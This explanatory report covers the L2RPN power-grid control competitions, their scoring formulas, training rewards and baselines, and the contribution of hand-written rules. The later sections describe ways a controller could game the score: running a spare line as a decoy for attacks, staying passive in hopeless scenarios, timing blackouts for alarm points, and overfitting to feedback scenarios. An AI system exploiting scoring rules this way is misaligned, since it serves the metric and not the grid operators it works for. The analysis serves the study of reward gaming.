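The squared version matches every value, so the competition almost certainly used it. It deducts less for small timing errors. In the published results, alarms raised exactly 10 minutes before a blackout received the full −200 penalty, so the edge of the window apparently did not count as valid.

A controller could guarantee an alarm at the right time by raising one at every step. To prevent this, the organisers gave each controller an *attention budget*, which represents the human operator's limited attention. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and a controller can raise one only if it has enough budget left. The budget recovers by 1.5 units per day while the controller raises no alarms, up to a maximum of 3. A controller with a full budget can therefore raise three alarms in a row, but must then wait 16 hours for the next. If a controller gives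 no warning before a blackout, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have used up its budget on earlier alarms.

The −200 penalty gives alarms a lot of influence on the score despite their low weight. Controller B from the worked example has an operating-cost score of 53.1. Its combined score is about −23 if it raises no valid alarm before its blackout, and about 67 if it raises a perfectly timed alarm for the right area. These rules also change the score for doing nothing. A do-nothing controller that completes a scenario earns 0 for cost and 100 for alarms, for a combined score of 30.

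Alarms also mattered in the final ranking. The winner, xd_silly, scored 59.80 for cost and 51.94 for alarms, while the fifth-placed team scored 42.21 and −5.50. After weighting, the difference in alarm scores accounts for about 17 of the 30 points between them, and cost for about 12.

The scoring code that participants could run themselves has the same weights. Grid2Op runs the reference controllers to find the fixed points of the scale and saves their results for later use. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* warns that Grid2Op doesn't always detect when it needs to recalculate these results. A researcher who changed a setting and forgot to clear them might compare a controller with a do-nothing run from the old environment. The score could then change for a reason unrelated to the controller's behaviour.

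### Batteries and curtailment in 2022

The 2022 contest went back to cost alone, but controllers now had batteries and could curtail wind and solar plants. Serré and colleagues describe the operating cost of each step as the sum of:

- energy losses times the market price;
- the cost of changing what generators produce, which depends on the energy market and covers curtailment as well as redispatching;
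- the energy that passes through batteries times a fixed price per MWh.

The cost of a blackout is the amount of electricity still to be supplied multiplied by the market price. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_wcci_2022_scores* uses this new cost function in the 2020 scoring program, so scores again range from −100 to 100, with the do-nothing controller at zero.

Because the price of battery use is fixed, batteries become cheaper relative to redispatching as the market price rises. Suppose using a battery costs €10 per MWh. At a market price of €50, handling 5 MWh costs €50 with the battery and €500 with redispatching under the 2020 formula. If the market price doubles, redispatching costs €1,000 and the battery still costs €50. A controller that switched from redispatching to batteries when the market price was high would be responding sensibly to cost, even if its action log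 showed no change in the state of the lines.

A controller that completes a scenario usually outscores one that doesn't, but Serré and colleagues overstate this when they say it always will. A blackout in the last step adds only one step's worth of unserved load, and a week of heavy redispatching can cost more than that.

### Renewables and alerts in 2023

The 2023 Île-de-France contest combined three scores. RTE (2023) builds them into one formula in the Grid2Op code:

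Score = 0.6 × operating-cost score + 0.25 × alert score + 0.15 × renewables score

The cost part again follows the 2020 method. The renewables part falls as a controller curtails more wind and solar power. The code sets minimum values of −300 for the alert part and −100 for the renewables part, so poor alerts could lower a controller's score far more than the alert part's weight of 0.25 suggests.

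Alerts replaced the alarms of 2021, which predicted that the controller was about to lose the grid. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) explains that an alert means the controller could not cope if a line failed within the next hour. The score depends on how well the alerts identify the attacks that the controller does not survive long enough for a human to respond. A perfect controller would never need to raise an alert. Whether an alert is correct therefore depends partly on the controller, and an alert that is right for a weak controller can be wrong for a strong one on the same grid.

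The final results published by Artelys fit the three weights.

| Team | Total | Cost | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys came first in this table because of its alerts. The second team ran the grid slightly more cheaply and curtailed much less, but it lost about 3 points on alerts after weighting. It isn't clear why van der Sar and colleagues put LJN ahead of Artelys.

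A secondary track tested whether controllers could adapt to a more realistic grid simulator. Its score left out alerts, and Artelys' figures are consistent with weights of 0.8 for cost and 0.2 for renewables, which keeps their original ratio. With these weights, Artelys' controller scored 66.24 on the main simulator, 61.74 on the new one, and 63.29 after further training on the new one. Its behaviour therefore depended somewhat on the simulator, but a change of this size doesn't show whether the controller had learned a quirk of the original simulator or just needed practice with the new one.

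### The score and the training reward

Participants chose their own training reward, but the organisers discouraged them from using the cost function directly. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore* warns that it "must not" serve as a reward, although the program stores it in the same form as one. The competition minimises cost, whereas reinforcement learning maximises reward, so a participant who missed the warning would train a controller to make running the grid as expensive as possible. The controller's behaviour might look like sabotage even though a sign error caused it.

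Baidu's RL_agent, which won both NeurIPS 2020 tracks, used a much simpler reward. Marot and colleagues report that it trained on survival time alone, while other teams combined several criteria or slightly customised Grid2Op's rewards. The worked example suggests that survival time was enough because, below 80 points, the score follows it so closely that a controller loses few points by ignoring everything else. RL_agent's reward gave it no reason to reduce energy losses, so its failure to win the points for lower losses is weak evidence that it could not have learned to reduce them.

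The score can still shape a controller that never trains on it, because participants see the leaderboard. CodaLab allowed each participant 20 submissions a day and up to 1,000 per phase, and Marot and colleagues counted more than 2,700 submissions in the feedback phase. Suppose a team trains ten controllers on survival time and one of them happens to exploit the scoring rules. If the team submits all ten and keeps the one with the highest score, it can keep the exploit without intending to. A researcher tracing the origin of such behavior would need to know how the team chose between versions as well as what reward it used.

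### A comparison of training rewards

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang show how much the choice of reward can matter in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026). They trained the same type of controller with six different rewards on the 14-substation grid. The controller is modelled on AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The controller's search starts when the most loaded line exceeds 98 per cent of its limit. The program simulates sequences of switching actions, finds the one that keeps the grid running longest, and trains the network to choose that sequence's first action.

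Each scenario lasted 8,064 steps, or four weeks. In the table, ρmax is the loading of the most heavily loaded line, and the last column gives the best average survival time over four training runs.

| Reward | Value at each step | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Binary survival | 1 while the grid operates; 0 for a game over or an illegal action | 7,937 |
| Original AlphaZero reward | e^(−u − 0.5n), where n is the number of disconnected lines | 7,485 |
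| Energy losses | Total load ÷ total generation − 0.9 | 6,705 |
| Composite | 30 × cost term + 200 × overload term + 20 × closeness to the original topology + 3 × spare-capacity term | 4,484 |
| MaxRho | 2 − ρmax | Lower than binary; graph only |
| PPO reward | 2 − ρmax − penalty + 0.1 for doing nothing | Lower than binary; graph only |

In the original AlphaZero reward, u measures stress on the lines. If no line is overloaded, u is ρmax − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Otherwise, u is the sum of ρ − 0.5 over the overloaded lines.

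The binary reward gave the best result, with controllers surviving 98.43 per cent of the available steps. Zetto and colleagues think the more detailed rewards did worse because they gave the search conflicting goals. A rearrangement that saves the grid may temporarily increase some line loadings, and a reward that penalises every increase could make the search reject it too early.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment favoured the binary reward in two ways. Zetto and colleagues judged the controllers by survival time, which is nearly what the binary reward measures, and the search also picked its actions by survival time. A contest that scored alarms or curtailment might have ranked the controllers differently. The energy-loss reward was also at a disadvantage because training with it was too slow to reach the planned 40 million steps in the time available. Results from a 14-substation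 grid may not carry over to the larger competition grids.

The formulas are at least as useful as the ranking for judging suspicious behaviour. Under the original AlphaZero reward, a grid with every line in service and ρmax at 0.6 gets a reward of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Disconnecting one line while ρmax stays the same lowers the reward to 0.55, the same as keeping every line connected with one overloaded at 1.1. A controller trained this way might leave a line connected even when disconnecting it would relieve an overload, although the competition score does not penalise disconnecting lines.

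The PPO reward, which Zetto and colleagues took from LJN's controller, has sharp steps. The penalty is zero until ρmax, the loading of the busiest line, reaches 0.8. It then jumps to 1, so the reward falls from 1.20 at a loading of 0.80 to 0.19 at 0.81. The penalty jumps again at 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Between those thresholds, an action has to lower ρmax by more than 0.1 to get a higher immediate reward than doing nothing. A controller trained on this reward might act aggressively to keep the busiest line just under 0.8 but do nothing about the same line at 0.88. The reward directly explains both behaviors, which would make no sense in terms of the competition score.

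## How strong are doing nothing and simple rules?

A controller that ignores a line at 88 per cent of its limit may have learned to do so from an odd training reward, but it may also be right, because the grid often needs no help. How often depends on the grid and the contest's rules. The organisers have tested passive and rule-based controllers since 2019 to set the difficulty.

### The baselines of 2019

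Marot and colleagues used three baselines when they designed the first contest. The do-nothing controller keeps the grid in its original arrangement, with every line in service and no substation split. A fixed-topology controller also never acts, but it keeps the grid in a different arrangement. A greedy controller simulates each individual action, as well as doing nothing, and takes whichever gives the best immediate result.

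The organisers set the difficulty so that overloads appeared 3 per cent of the time under the do-nothing controller. The standard 14-substation grid has no thermal limits, so the organisers invented them. Power can cross this grid by two main routes, and they set tight limits mostly along one of them, because no rearrangement would have helped if both had overloaded at once. They gave most other lines more capacity than they would ever need in the original arrangement.

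The overloads also came at predictable times. In the organisers' counts from 50 month-long scenarios, about half fell in the evening peak and nearly a third around midday. Fewer than one in 200 fell at a weekend, and none fell between two and five in the morning. A passive controller and an expert one could have behaved identically for most of the week.

An ensemble of fixed topologies selected by experts solved 85 per cent of the overloads. This seems to mean that for each of these overloads, at least one of the topologies would have avoided it. Solutions therefore existed, but no controller achieved that figure, since a real one would have to know which topology to use and reach it in time.

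The greedy controller did poorly in some scenarios because it tended to get stuck in bad configurations. Suppose the busiest line is at ρ = 0.97. Splitting substation X would raise the highest loading to 1.03 and splitting substation Y would raise it to 1.01, but splitting both would lower it to 0.80. The rules allow one substation per step, so a greedy controller compares 1.03, 1.01 and 0.97 and does nothing. It will do the same at the next step. The controller never evaluates actions two steps ahead, so it misses the two-step solution, and an observer who knew about that solution might mistake this for a refusal to use it.

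The test scenarios rewarded restraint. Marot and colleagues included one scenario with no overloads, to detect controllers that acted at random, and others in which the overloads disappeared without intervention, to detect controllers that overreacted.

Only three entries finished all ten test scenarios, two of them from the team Geirina. The third was LearningRL, which relied on its neural network and never called the simulate function. Smart Dispatcher, an expert system that checked its actions by simulation, failed one scenario. The organisers later ran the controllers on a larger set of month-long scenarios. Geirina's failed 5, Smart Dispatcher failed 9 and LearningRL failed 11, so the expert system, which had lost to LearningRL in the contest, was slightly more reliable over longer periods.

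Doing little was safe in 2019, but it did not earn the most points. To estimate the best possible score, the organisers built an "oracle" that knew the whole scenario in advance and could plan the best path through thousands of grid arrangements. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and the oracle scores 100, Geirina's controller averaged about 72 over the ten scenarios and Smart Dispatcher about 43. The oracle changed the grid every two or three steps, far more often than most entrants, so a controller that rarely acted was probably not maximising its score.

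### How long the grid survives without help

Since 2020, the do-nothing controller has scored zero by definition, so survival time is a more informative measure of its performance. Marot and colleagues show survival times for the 2020 test scenarios only as colours on a chart, but van der Sar and colleagues give figures for the 14-substation practice grid in Grid2Op. They tested a do-nothing controller, a greedy controller and a learned one on scenarios of about 8,000 steps, or four weeks.

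The learned controller used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that improves a policy in small steps. Van der Sar and colleagues trained one version with an opponent and one without, five times each, and averaged the results. The greedy and learned controllers both acted only when a line exceeded 95 per cent of its limit, and both followed a rule for reconnecting lines.

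| Controller | Steps survived, no opponent | Steps survived, with opponent | Computing time when active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% | Under 0.1 ms |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% | About 370 ms |
| PPO, trained without opponent | 87.3% | 4.7% | About 2 ms |
| PPO, trained with opponent | 57.9% | 5.7% | About 2 ms |

Without an opponent, the do-nothing controller lasted almost six days on average but never completed a scenario. The grid was overloaded for only 0.185 per cent of the time. If that percentage refers to the steps the controller survived, the average scenario contained about three overloaded steps, which is roughly how long Grid2Op's default settings let a line stay overloaded before it trips. Apparently, doing nothing was adequate for more than 99 per cent of those steps, but the few overloaded ones were enough to end the run.

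With the opponent, the do-nothing controller lasted about 13 hours. None of the other controllers completed a scenario either, so the opponent made this small grid nearly unmanageable. Low survival there is weak evidence of a controller's skill or lack of it.

The greedy controller beat both learned controllers in both environments, without any training. It also did much better than the 2019 greedy baseline. One likely reason is that it acted only when a line was close to its limit, so it had fewer chances to put the grid into a bad arrangement. However, the simulator and thermal limits had also changed, so the activation rule may not fully explain the improvement.

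The greedy controller took almost 190 times as long as the neural network to make each decision, even with only 133 actions to try. It would be far too slow if it had to try all of the roughly 65,000 actions on the 36-substation grid. Greedy controllers therefore need a shortlist of actions on larger grids, and much of their strength depends on who chose the shortlist and how.

Van der Sar and colleagues also tried a shortlist of nine actions that another research team had picked for their robustness. The shortlist cut the greedy controller's survival from 100 to 52 per cent when there was no opponent, but raised it slightly, from 9.0 to 9.9 per cent, when there was one. So a controller with the wrong shortlist can fail on an overload it would easily have solved with another one.

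### Rules on the 2020 leaderboards

The simplest active rule is to reconnect any line that is out of service as soon as the environment allows it. This helps because the do-nothing controller leaves a line out even after its maintenance has ended. In a comparison by Marot and colleagues, the rule scored 25.75 points in the WCCI 2020 environment, which has maintenance but no opponent. That is about a third of the best controller's 73.73, achieved without rearranging any substations.

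In the NeurIPS 2020 environment, where the opponent also disconnects lines, the same reconnection rule scored 10.76 and the best controller 61.05. A learned WCCI controller that had never trained against an opponent fell from 58.21 to 19.10, losing most of its lead over the rule.

The organisers also offered a stronger baseline, their Adaptive Expert System. It uses estimates of how power shifts between lines to rank possible topology actions, simulates the most promising ones and takes the best. It scored about 25 on the robustness track, which Marot and colleagues call a very decent base score. About 15 participants beat it on that track, and roughly half as many did on the adaptability track.

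Other rule-based controllers did far better than the organisers' own. These were the top five on each track:

| Place | Robustness track | Score | Adaptability track | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rl_agent | 59.26 | rl_agent | 51.06 |
| 2 | binbinchen | 46.89 | kunjietang (rules) | 49.32 |
| 3 | lujixiang | 44.62 | lujixiang | 49.26 |
| 4 | djmax008 | 43.16 | djmax008 | 42.70 |
| 5 | tlEEmCES (rules) | 41.38 | TonyS | 28.02 |

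Kunjietang's controller used simulation to test actions from an ordered list of about 200 topology actions. It finished less than two points behind Baidu's winning controller and ahead of eight learned controllers in the top ten. On the robustness track, TlEEmCES took a similar approach, with an optimisation method for redispatching. It finished 18 points behind the winner but less than six behind second place.

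Marot and colleagues say that Baidu, Huawei, State Grid of China and Geirina led both tracks, in that order. If so, kunjietang was an account of the Huawei team, which had entered a learned controller as binbinchen on the other track. Some teams spent about two months on one track and only two or three weeks on the other, so the team may have chosen rules because a rule-based controller is quicker to build, not because learning had failed.

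The label "learned" also hides how much these controllers had in common with the rule-based ones. Besides simulating actions before taking them, all of the top ten on both tracks cut the list of possible actions to 1,000 or fewer. They also all used hand-written rules, such as:

- do nothing unless a line is close to its limit;
- reconnect lines after maintenance or an attack as soon as possible;
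- return the grid to its original arrangement when it is safe to do so.

In a typical entry, the neural network affected the agent's actions only in the small share of steps when a line was in danger. Even then, it proposed a few actions from a list that a person or a search program had already shortened, and the agent used a simulator to choose between them.

Some scenarios were probably beyond any controller. On the robustness track, no one completed 9 of the 24 scenarios. Marot and colleagues judged four of these hard but feasible with topology actions alone, and thought three more also needed redispatching. The last two looked almost impossible without tools the contest did not offer, such as voltage control. On the adaptability track, three of the seven unfinished scenarios began with so many overloads that they appeared infeasible. Failing one of these scenarios is very weak evidence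 of poor control, and even weaker evidence of anything deliberate.

### How much learning added

Huawei's binbinchen is the most useful case, because the team built its controller in stages and Marot and colleagues give an approximate score for each stage. The team first ran a greedy search over all the actions to find about 200 useful ones. An expert controller that searched this shortlist scored between 40 and 45. The team then trained a neural network to imitate the expert. The network scored about 40, and reinforcement learning raised its score to nearly 50.

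Reinforcement learning therefore raised the imitating network's score by about 10 points, which put it only 5 to 10 points above the rule-based expert. Most of the final score was achievable without learning from reward. The improvement still matters because the greedy expert could not plan ahead, and the team used reinforcement learning partly to fix that.

Baidu's gain from learning was larger. Its rl_agent had reached about 45 points by the middle of the competition, as had the other two leading teams. Ten days before the end, the team began to train its neural network by an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the network and favours those that improve results. This added about 10 points. The final controller still used a shortlist of 1,000 actions and simulated the ones the network ranked highest before choosing one. But these rules don't seem to explain the late improvement,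 since the other leading teams had similar rules and remained near 45 points.

### Winners from 2021 to 2023

Later winners kept the same basic design and added more methods around it. The table follows the descriptions by van der Sar and colleagues.

| Contest and place | How it chose topology actions | How it changed generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first | Neural network, apparently from Baidu's 2020 controller; multi-step actions if one was not enough | Simulated redispatching in emergencies |
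| 2021, second | Greedy search over Huawei's 208 actions | None described |
| 2021, third | AlphaZero-style search | None described |
| 2022, first | AlphaZero-style search over 2,000 actions | Cross-entropy optimisation |
| 2022, second | Brute-force search over 314 actions | Convex optimisation |
| 2022, third | Greedy choice from 1,000 randomly selected line switches | Redispatching combined with the switches |
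| 2023, LJN | Imitation followed by PPO | Convex optimisation |
| 2023, Artelys | Imitation followed by PPO | Convex optimisation |

Cross-entropy optimisation and convex optimisation both work without a trained policy. Cross-entropy optimisation tries many random adjustments, keeps the best and searches near them. Convex optimisation directly solves a simplified mathematical version of the problem.

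The second-placed controller of 2021 used no learning to operate the grid, although a neural network helped it decide when to raise alarms. In 2022, the second- and third-placed controllers used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its search method. The third-placed team did not split substations, even though the competition series was set up to explore that flexibility.

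Controllers with a learned component still took the first places. But a controller can rank high in these contests without a learned policy, so a high rank can't be evidence that a policy learned to exploit the score. If a brute-force search behaves strangely, the cause must be its list of actions, its rule for comparing them, the simulator or its designers' choices.

### RL2Grid and the effect of hand-written rules

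Competition entries differ in too many ways to show what each part contributes. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) added hand-written rules one at a time to standard learning methods in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark built on Grid2Op with month-long scenarios and common grids, rewards and lists of actions.

They tested PPO alongside deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn a value for each action and choose the action with the highest value, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. They trained each method alone, then with an "idle" rule that prevents action below 95 per cent loading, and then with a "recovery" rule that also restores the original arrangement when the grid is safe. The table gives the share of a month survived in that order, with 50 topology actions available.

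| Grid | DQN | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 7%, 86%, 74% | 74%, 99%, 97% | 17%, 56%, 16% |
| 36 substations, opponent | 4%, 14%, 19% | 6%, 17%, 29% | 1%, 10%, 13% |
| 118 substations | 6%, 17%, 18% | 7%, 13%, 18% | 15%, 18%, 19% |
| 118 substations, opponent and batteries | 7%, 19%, 27% | 4%, 18%, 28% | 1%, 15%, 19% |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised DQN's survival from 7 to 86 per cent with the same learning method, reward and available actions. The controllers with rules even had less practice in the 48 hours allowed for each training run, because checking the rules took time.

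Marchesini and colleagues suggest that staying idle works better than restoring the original arrangement. Their results support this on the 14-substation grid, but restoring the arrangement did better with all three methods on the three larger grids, so the best rule seems to depend on the grid.

The comparison has no rules-only controller, so it shows that learning with rules beats learning without them, but not whether the learned policy added anything to the rules. A controller that followed the idle rule and then picked at random from the 50 actions would have helped answer that question. This matters because the 50 actions were already the best of a large sample, which Marchesini and colleagues had ranked by how long the grid survived with them.

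### Changing the rules around a trained policy

The numerical study by van der Sar and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. In one experiment without an opponent, they trained PPO controllers to act above 95 per cent loading, then changed only the threshold at which the finished controllers became active.

| Threshold after training | Steps survived | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
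| 80% | 19.1% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 66.7% | 42.4% |
| 95% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| 99% | 95.8% | 91.6% |

Changing one number in the settings raised the same policy's survival from 19 to 96 per cent. At the lowest threshold, the trained controllers did slightly worse than doing nothing, which reached 20.9 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that these networks had never practised on a grid with its busiest line at 85 per cent. But unfamiliarity cannot explain everything, because controllers trained to act at the 80 per cent threshold also did better when they waited longer. They survived 45 per cent of the steps with that threshold and 79 per cent when van der Sar and colleagues raised it to 95 per cent.

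The training reward mattered much less in this setting. Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO with six different rewards, and average survival ranged only from 84 to 89 per cent. For controllers trained against an opponent and then run without one, the range was 45 to 74 per cent. Zetto and colleagues also found large differences between rewards in August 2026, using another learning method. The reward can matter a great deal, but a researcher who sees unexpected passivity should check the activation threshold first.

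Reconnection had a similar effect when the opponent attacked lines. The PPO controllers trained without an opponent survived 4.7 per cent of the steps with the reconnection rule and 2.4 per cent when van der Sar and colleagues switched it off. Doing nothing reached 1.9 per cent. Switching off the rule, which no network had learned, therefore removed more than four-fifths of the controllers' advantage over doing nothing.

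Learned policies can still be useful. With no opponent and the 99 per cent threshold in both training and testing, PPO survived 97 per cent of the steps, compared with 100 per cent for the greedy controller, and needed far less computing. Van der Sar and colleagues also report that, in some studies, networks trained to imitate greedy experts outperformed those experts and made decisions faster. The best search-based controllers of Zetto and colleagues did about as well on a grid of the same size, though they too acted only when a line was close to its limit.

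### Improvements by Lehna and co-authors

Lehna and co-authors improved Huawei's 2020 design in two later studies, which van der Sar and colleagues summarise. In the first, they raised its score on the robustness track from 46.89 to 49.12. They expanded the list of actions from 208 to 508 by adding ones that would keep the grid safe if another line failed. They also added a rule for returning to the original arrangement and improved the code. Because they made these changes together, the gain of about two points doesn't show how much the learned policy improved.

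In their second study, Lehna and co-authors used the 118-substation grid of 2022. They recorded which complete arrangements had kept the grid safe after an earlier problem and saved the most common ones as targets. When loading rises, the new controller tries to move the grid towards one of these targets, which may take several actions. Average survival rose 24 per cent, from 1,160 steps to 1,436. The designers had stored the targets in advance, but someone reading the action log might see several coordinated changes before any line overloads and think the controller had made its own long-term plan.

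### Reading a score or an action log

Each of the usual components can produce behaviour that looks strategic.

| Observed behaviour | Possible explanation outside the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Leaves a line at 94% for hours | The activation threshold is 95% |
| Reconnects an attacked line at the first legal moment | A reconnection rule |
| Reverses its own changes once loading falls | A recovery rule |
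| Ignores a rearrangement that would solve the overload | The action is missing from the shortlist |
| Rejects the action that the network rated highest | The simulator predicted a worse result |
| Restores the grid only in the early morning | A rule that depends on the time of day |

The last example comes from a real 2025 controller described by Van der Sar and colleagues. It restores the original arrangement only between three and six in the morning, because its designers expected the grid to be more stable then. A researcher who hadn't seen the code might suspect that the controller had learned something about the test scenarios.

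The activation threshold could produce a decoy line by accident. Suppose a controller becomes active at 99 per cent loading, and one dispensable line is at 97 per cent most afternoons. The controller leaves the line alone, the line draws the opponent's attacks, and the score rises. The learned policy did not cause this, because the threshold kept it inactive. The policy would become active if the threshold were lowered to 95 per cent, and only then could its treatment of the line be evidence of what it had learned.

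## Which exploitable regularities are on record?

A controller has a reason to sacrifice a spare line only if the rules reward it for doing so. Several rules in these contests rewarded something other than good operation, but the published accounts of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 contests describe no controller that deliberately exploited one of them. This is limited evidence that none did, because the organisers report looking for deliberate behaviour only in 2021, and only in the scenarios that the two best controllers failed. It is still an open question whether any controller did so in 2022 or 2023.

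The table sorts the regularities by the evidence for them. "Reported" means the organisers described the problem themselves, "derived" means it follows from published rules or code, and "conjectured" means it is a guess nobody seems to have checked.

| Regularity | Contest | Evidence | Known effect on a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overloaded line earns zero, however bad the overload | 2019 | Reported | One team chose a different training reward |
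| Large point changes near the do-nothing result | 2020 | Reported | Some lost up to 20 points |
| Starts with overloads that nobody could solve | 2020 | Reported | No gain known |
| Repeated feedback on the same hidden scenarios | 2020 | Reported | One team overfitted |
| A published attack rule | 2020 | Reported | Several trained against it |
| Full points for an idle line | 2019 | Derived | No gain known |
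| No penalty for illegal actions | 2020 onwards | Derived | No gain known |
| Alarm points for failing predictably | 2021 | Derived | Seen in the organisers' own test |
| A well-timed deliberate blackout | 2021 | Derived | Organisers looked and saw none |
| Failing to make an alert correct | 2023 | Conjectured | No gain known |
| Finishing with empty batteries | 2022 | Conjectured | No gain known |

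The table omits the 20 points offered in 2020 for cutting energy losses, because a controller can earn them only by wasting less energy, which serves the grid. No team won these points, and Marot and colleagues wonder what incentive would persuade participants to try.

### Overloads in the 2019 score

In the 2019 competition, each power line added 1 − ρ² points to the score per step up to its thermal limit and nothing above it. Marot and colleagues say this made the score a poor training reward, because it didn't show whether an overload was getting better or worse. The LearningRL team instead used its own reward, with a strong penalty for overloads, to train its controller.

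The flat part of the score could also reward a controller for making an overload worse. Suppose one line is at ρ = 1.05 and another is at 0.80, for a combined score of 0.36. If the controller shifts current onto the overloaded line and the loadings become 1.40 and 0.50, the combined score rises to 0.75.

That gain of 0.39 points per step would not last, because the overloaded line would trip after two steps and could start a cascade. The controller would have risked thousands of points to gain less than one. If a controller did this, it would most likely be because it looked only one step ahead.

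### Hopeless starts and the steep scale below zero

Marot and colleagues recommend a new criterion to filter out "hot start" scenarios, like the three infeasible ones on the 2020 adaptability track. Two came from an energy mix with 27 per cent renewables, and the third from a mix with 32 per cent, slightly above the training data's range of 10 to 30 per cent.

Hopeless starts matter more than they seem to because the scoring scale is steep below zero. In the earlier example of a do-nothing controller that lasts 15 steps, failing three steps sooner lowers the score by 20 points, while lasting three steps longer raises it by only about 0.1. If a failed rescue always ends the run three steps sooner, a rescue is worth attempting only if the chance of saving the whole scenario is above one in five.

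A controller could therefore protect its score by doing nothing whenever a scenario starts badly. This would count as an exploit if the controller had a fair chance of saving the grid but stayed passive to protect its score. If the grid could not have been saved, doing nothing was as good as any other action, and the log would look the same in both cases.

The amounts are large enough to affect a ranking. A difference of 20 points on each of three scenarios changes the average over 24 scenarios by 2.5 points. On the adaptability track, the first three teams were within 1.8 points of each other, and second and third were 0.06 points apart. A few steps in hopeless scenarios could have decided those places, though there is no evidence that they did.

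### Tuning to the feedback scenarios

During the main phase of the 2020 competition, participants could submit a controller, see how long it survived in each hidden validation scenario, revise it and resubmit. The organisers then ran the last submission on different scenarios for the final ranking. Most of the best teams scored similarly in both phases. The exception was UN-aiGridOperator, which lost 10 points in the final test. Marot and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, meaning the team had fitted its controller too closely to the validation scenarios.

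Overfitting doesn't require a controller that recognises particular scenarios. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of equal skill, and luck makes their validation scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 9 points above their true level. If the team keeps that version, it can expect to lose those 9 points on new scenarios, although nobody has tried to cheat and no version is any better at exploiting the scenarios than the others. (The numbers are invented, but they show that selection alone could produce a loss of the reported size.)

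The hidden test removed most of the incentive to overfit, but not all of it. The organisers gave prizes to teams that shared their submissions publicly, with a deadline on CodaLab of 12 October, before the final test began. They awarded five prizes of $400 by score, so a team could have won money with a controller that did well only on the feedback scenarios. UN-aiGridOperator came first among the open submissions in that phase, though it isn't clear how much overfitting contributed.

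### The opponent of 2020

Participants on the robustness track knew how the opponent worked. The organisers disclosed it, included a notebook about it in the starting kit, and told participants that the final test would use the same one. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe its rules:

- It could attack only ten lines, which were also the lines that scheduled maintenance could take out of service.
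- It attacked once in every 24-hour period, at a random time, and kept the line disconnected for four hours.
- It chose a line at random with weights of ρ ÷ α, where ρ is the line's loading at that moment and α is its average loading over time.

The division by α limits how well a decoy line could work. A line that is always heavily loaded has a high average, so the opponent doesn't attack it more often than the others. To attract attacks, a controller has to load the line above its usual level. This keeps working only if the organisers fixed the averages beforehand, since an average that kept updating would rise to match the new loading.

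Suppose the averages are fixed and all ten lines are at their usual loading, so each has a 10 per cent chance of being the target. If the controller doubles the loading of one dispensable line, that line's weight rises from 1 to 2 and its chance of being the target rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18 per cent. Over seven attacks in a week, it would take 1.3 attacks on average instead of 0.7. The other nine lines would between them face a little more than one fewer attack every two weeks, a modest benefit for running a line at twice its usual loading.

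A controller can also make an important line a less likely target by reducing its loading. Unlike the decoy, this does not involve making part of the grid worse. It would raise the score partly through the opponent's targeting rule, but a good operator would do the same thing for ordinary reasons.

A controller could use two other regularities in the rules. First, 49 of the grid's 59 lines were never attacked, so a controller could ignore what would happen if one of those failed. Second, once the day's attack had begun, no other could start until the next 24-hour period, a guarantee that real operators don't have. The attack time was random, so on average no new attack was possible for half of each day. A controller that remembered whether the attack had happened could drop its precautions for the rest of the period and perhaps save on redispatching.

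The organisers removed the second regularity in 2021. Marot and colleagues explain that they did not want controllers to predict the opponent's behaviour and adapt specifically to it. They drew the attack times at random, averaging about one attack a day, and varied the length of each attack between two and eight hours. But the opponent still targeted only the same ten lines and was still more likely to attack heavily loaded ones, so the decoy strategy remained possible in principle.

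### Robustness or adaptation?

Omnes and colleagues made the earlier comparison of the WCCI and NeurIPS 2020 environments, testing four leading controllers and two baselines. The last column shows what share of its first score each controller kept.

| Controller | Trained with the opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 | 86% |
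| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 | 82% |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 | 61% |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 | 33% |
| Reconnection rule | Not trained | 25.75 | 10.76 | 42% |
| Do-nothing | Not trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not applicable |

The three controllers that had trained with the opponent did much better against it than zenghsh3, which had not. They also did better when there was no opponent, which would have no obvious explanation if they had only learned tricks for beating one attacker.

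But the comparison includes only one strong controller trained without the opponent, and Omnes and colleagues say they cannot draw a full conclusion from it. In their later retrospective, the organisers cite the same table and state the benefit of training with an opponent more firmly. They also mention that zenghsh3 came from Baidu, like rl_agent. This makes them a slightly better comparison than two unrelated teams, but rl_agent also had the advantage of its late evolutionary training.

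The fall in zenghsh3's score is also weaker evidence of dependence on a grid without attacks than it looks. The reconnection rule involves no learning, so it could not have developed that dependence, yet it also lost more than half its score. Attacks make the grid harder to run. They also make the do-nothing controller fail sooner, which moves the zero point of the scale, so scores in the two environments aren't strictly comparable.

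Lujixiang lost 29 points despite having trained with the opponent. Omnes and colleagues attribute its high score in the peaceful environment to better management of energy losses and note that it failed one scenario even there. Points for lower losses may therefore have been easier to earn when nothing was attacking the grid.

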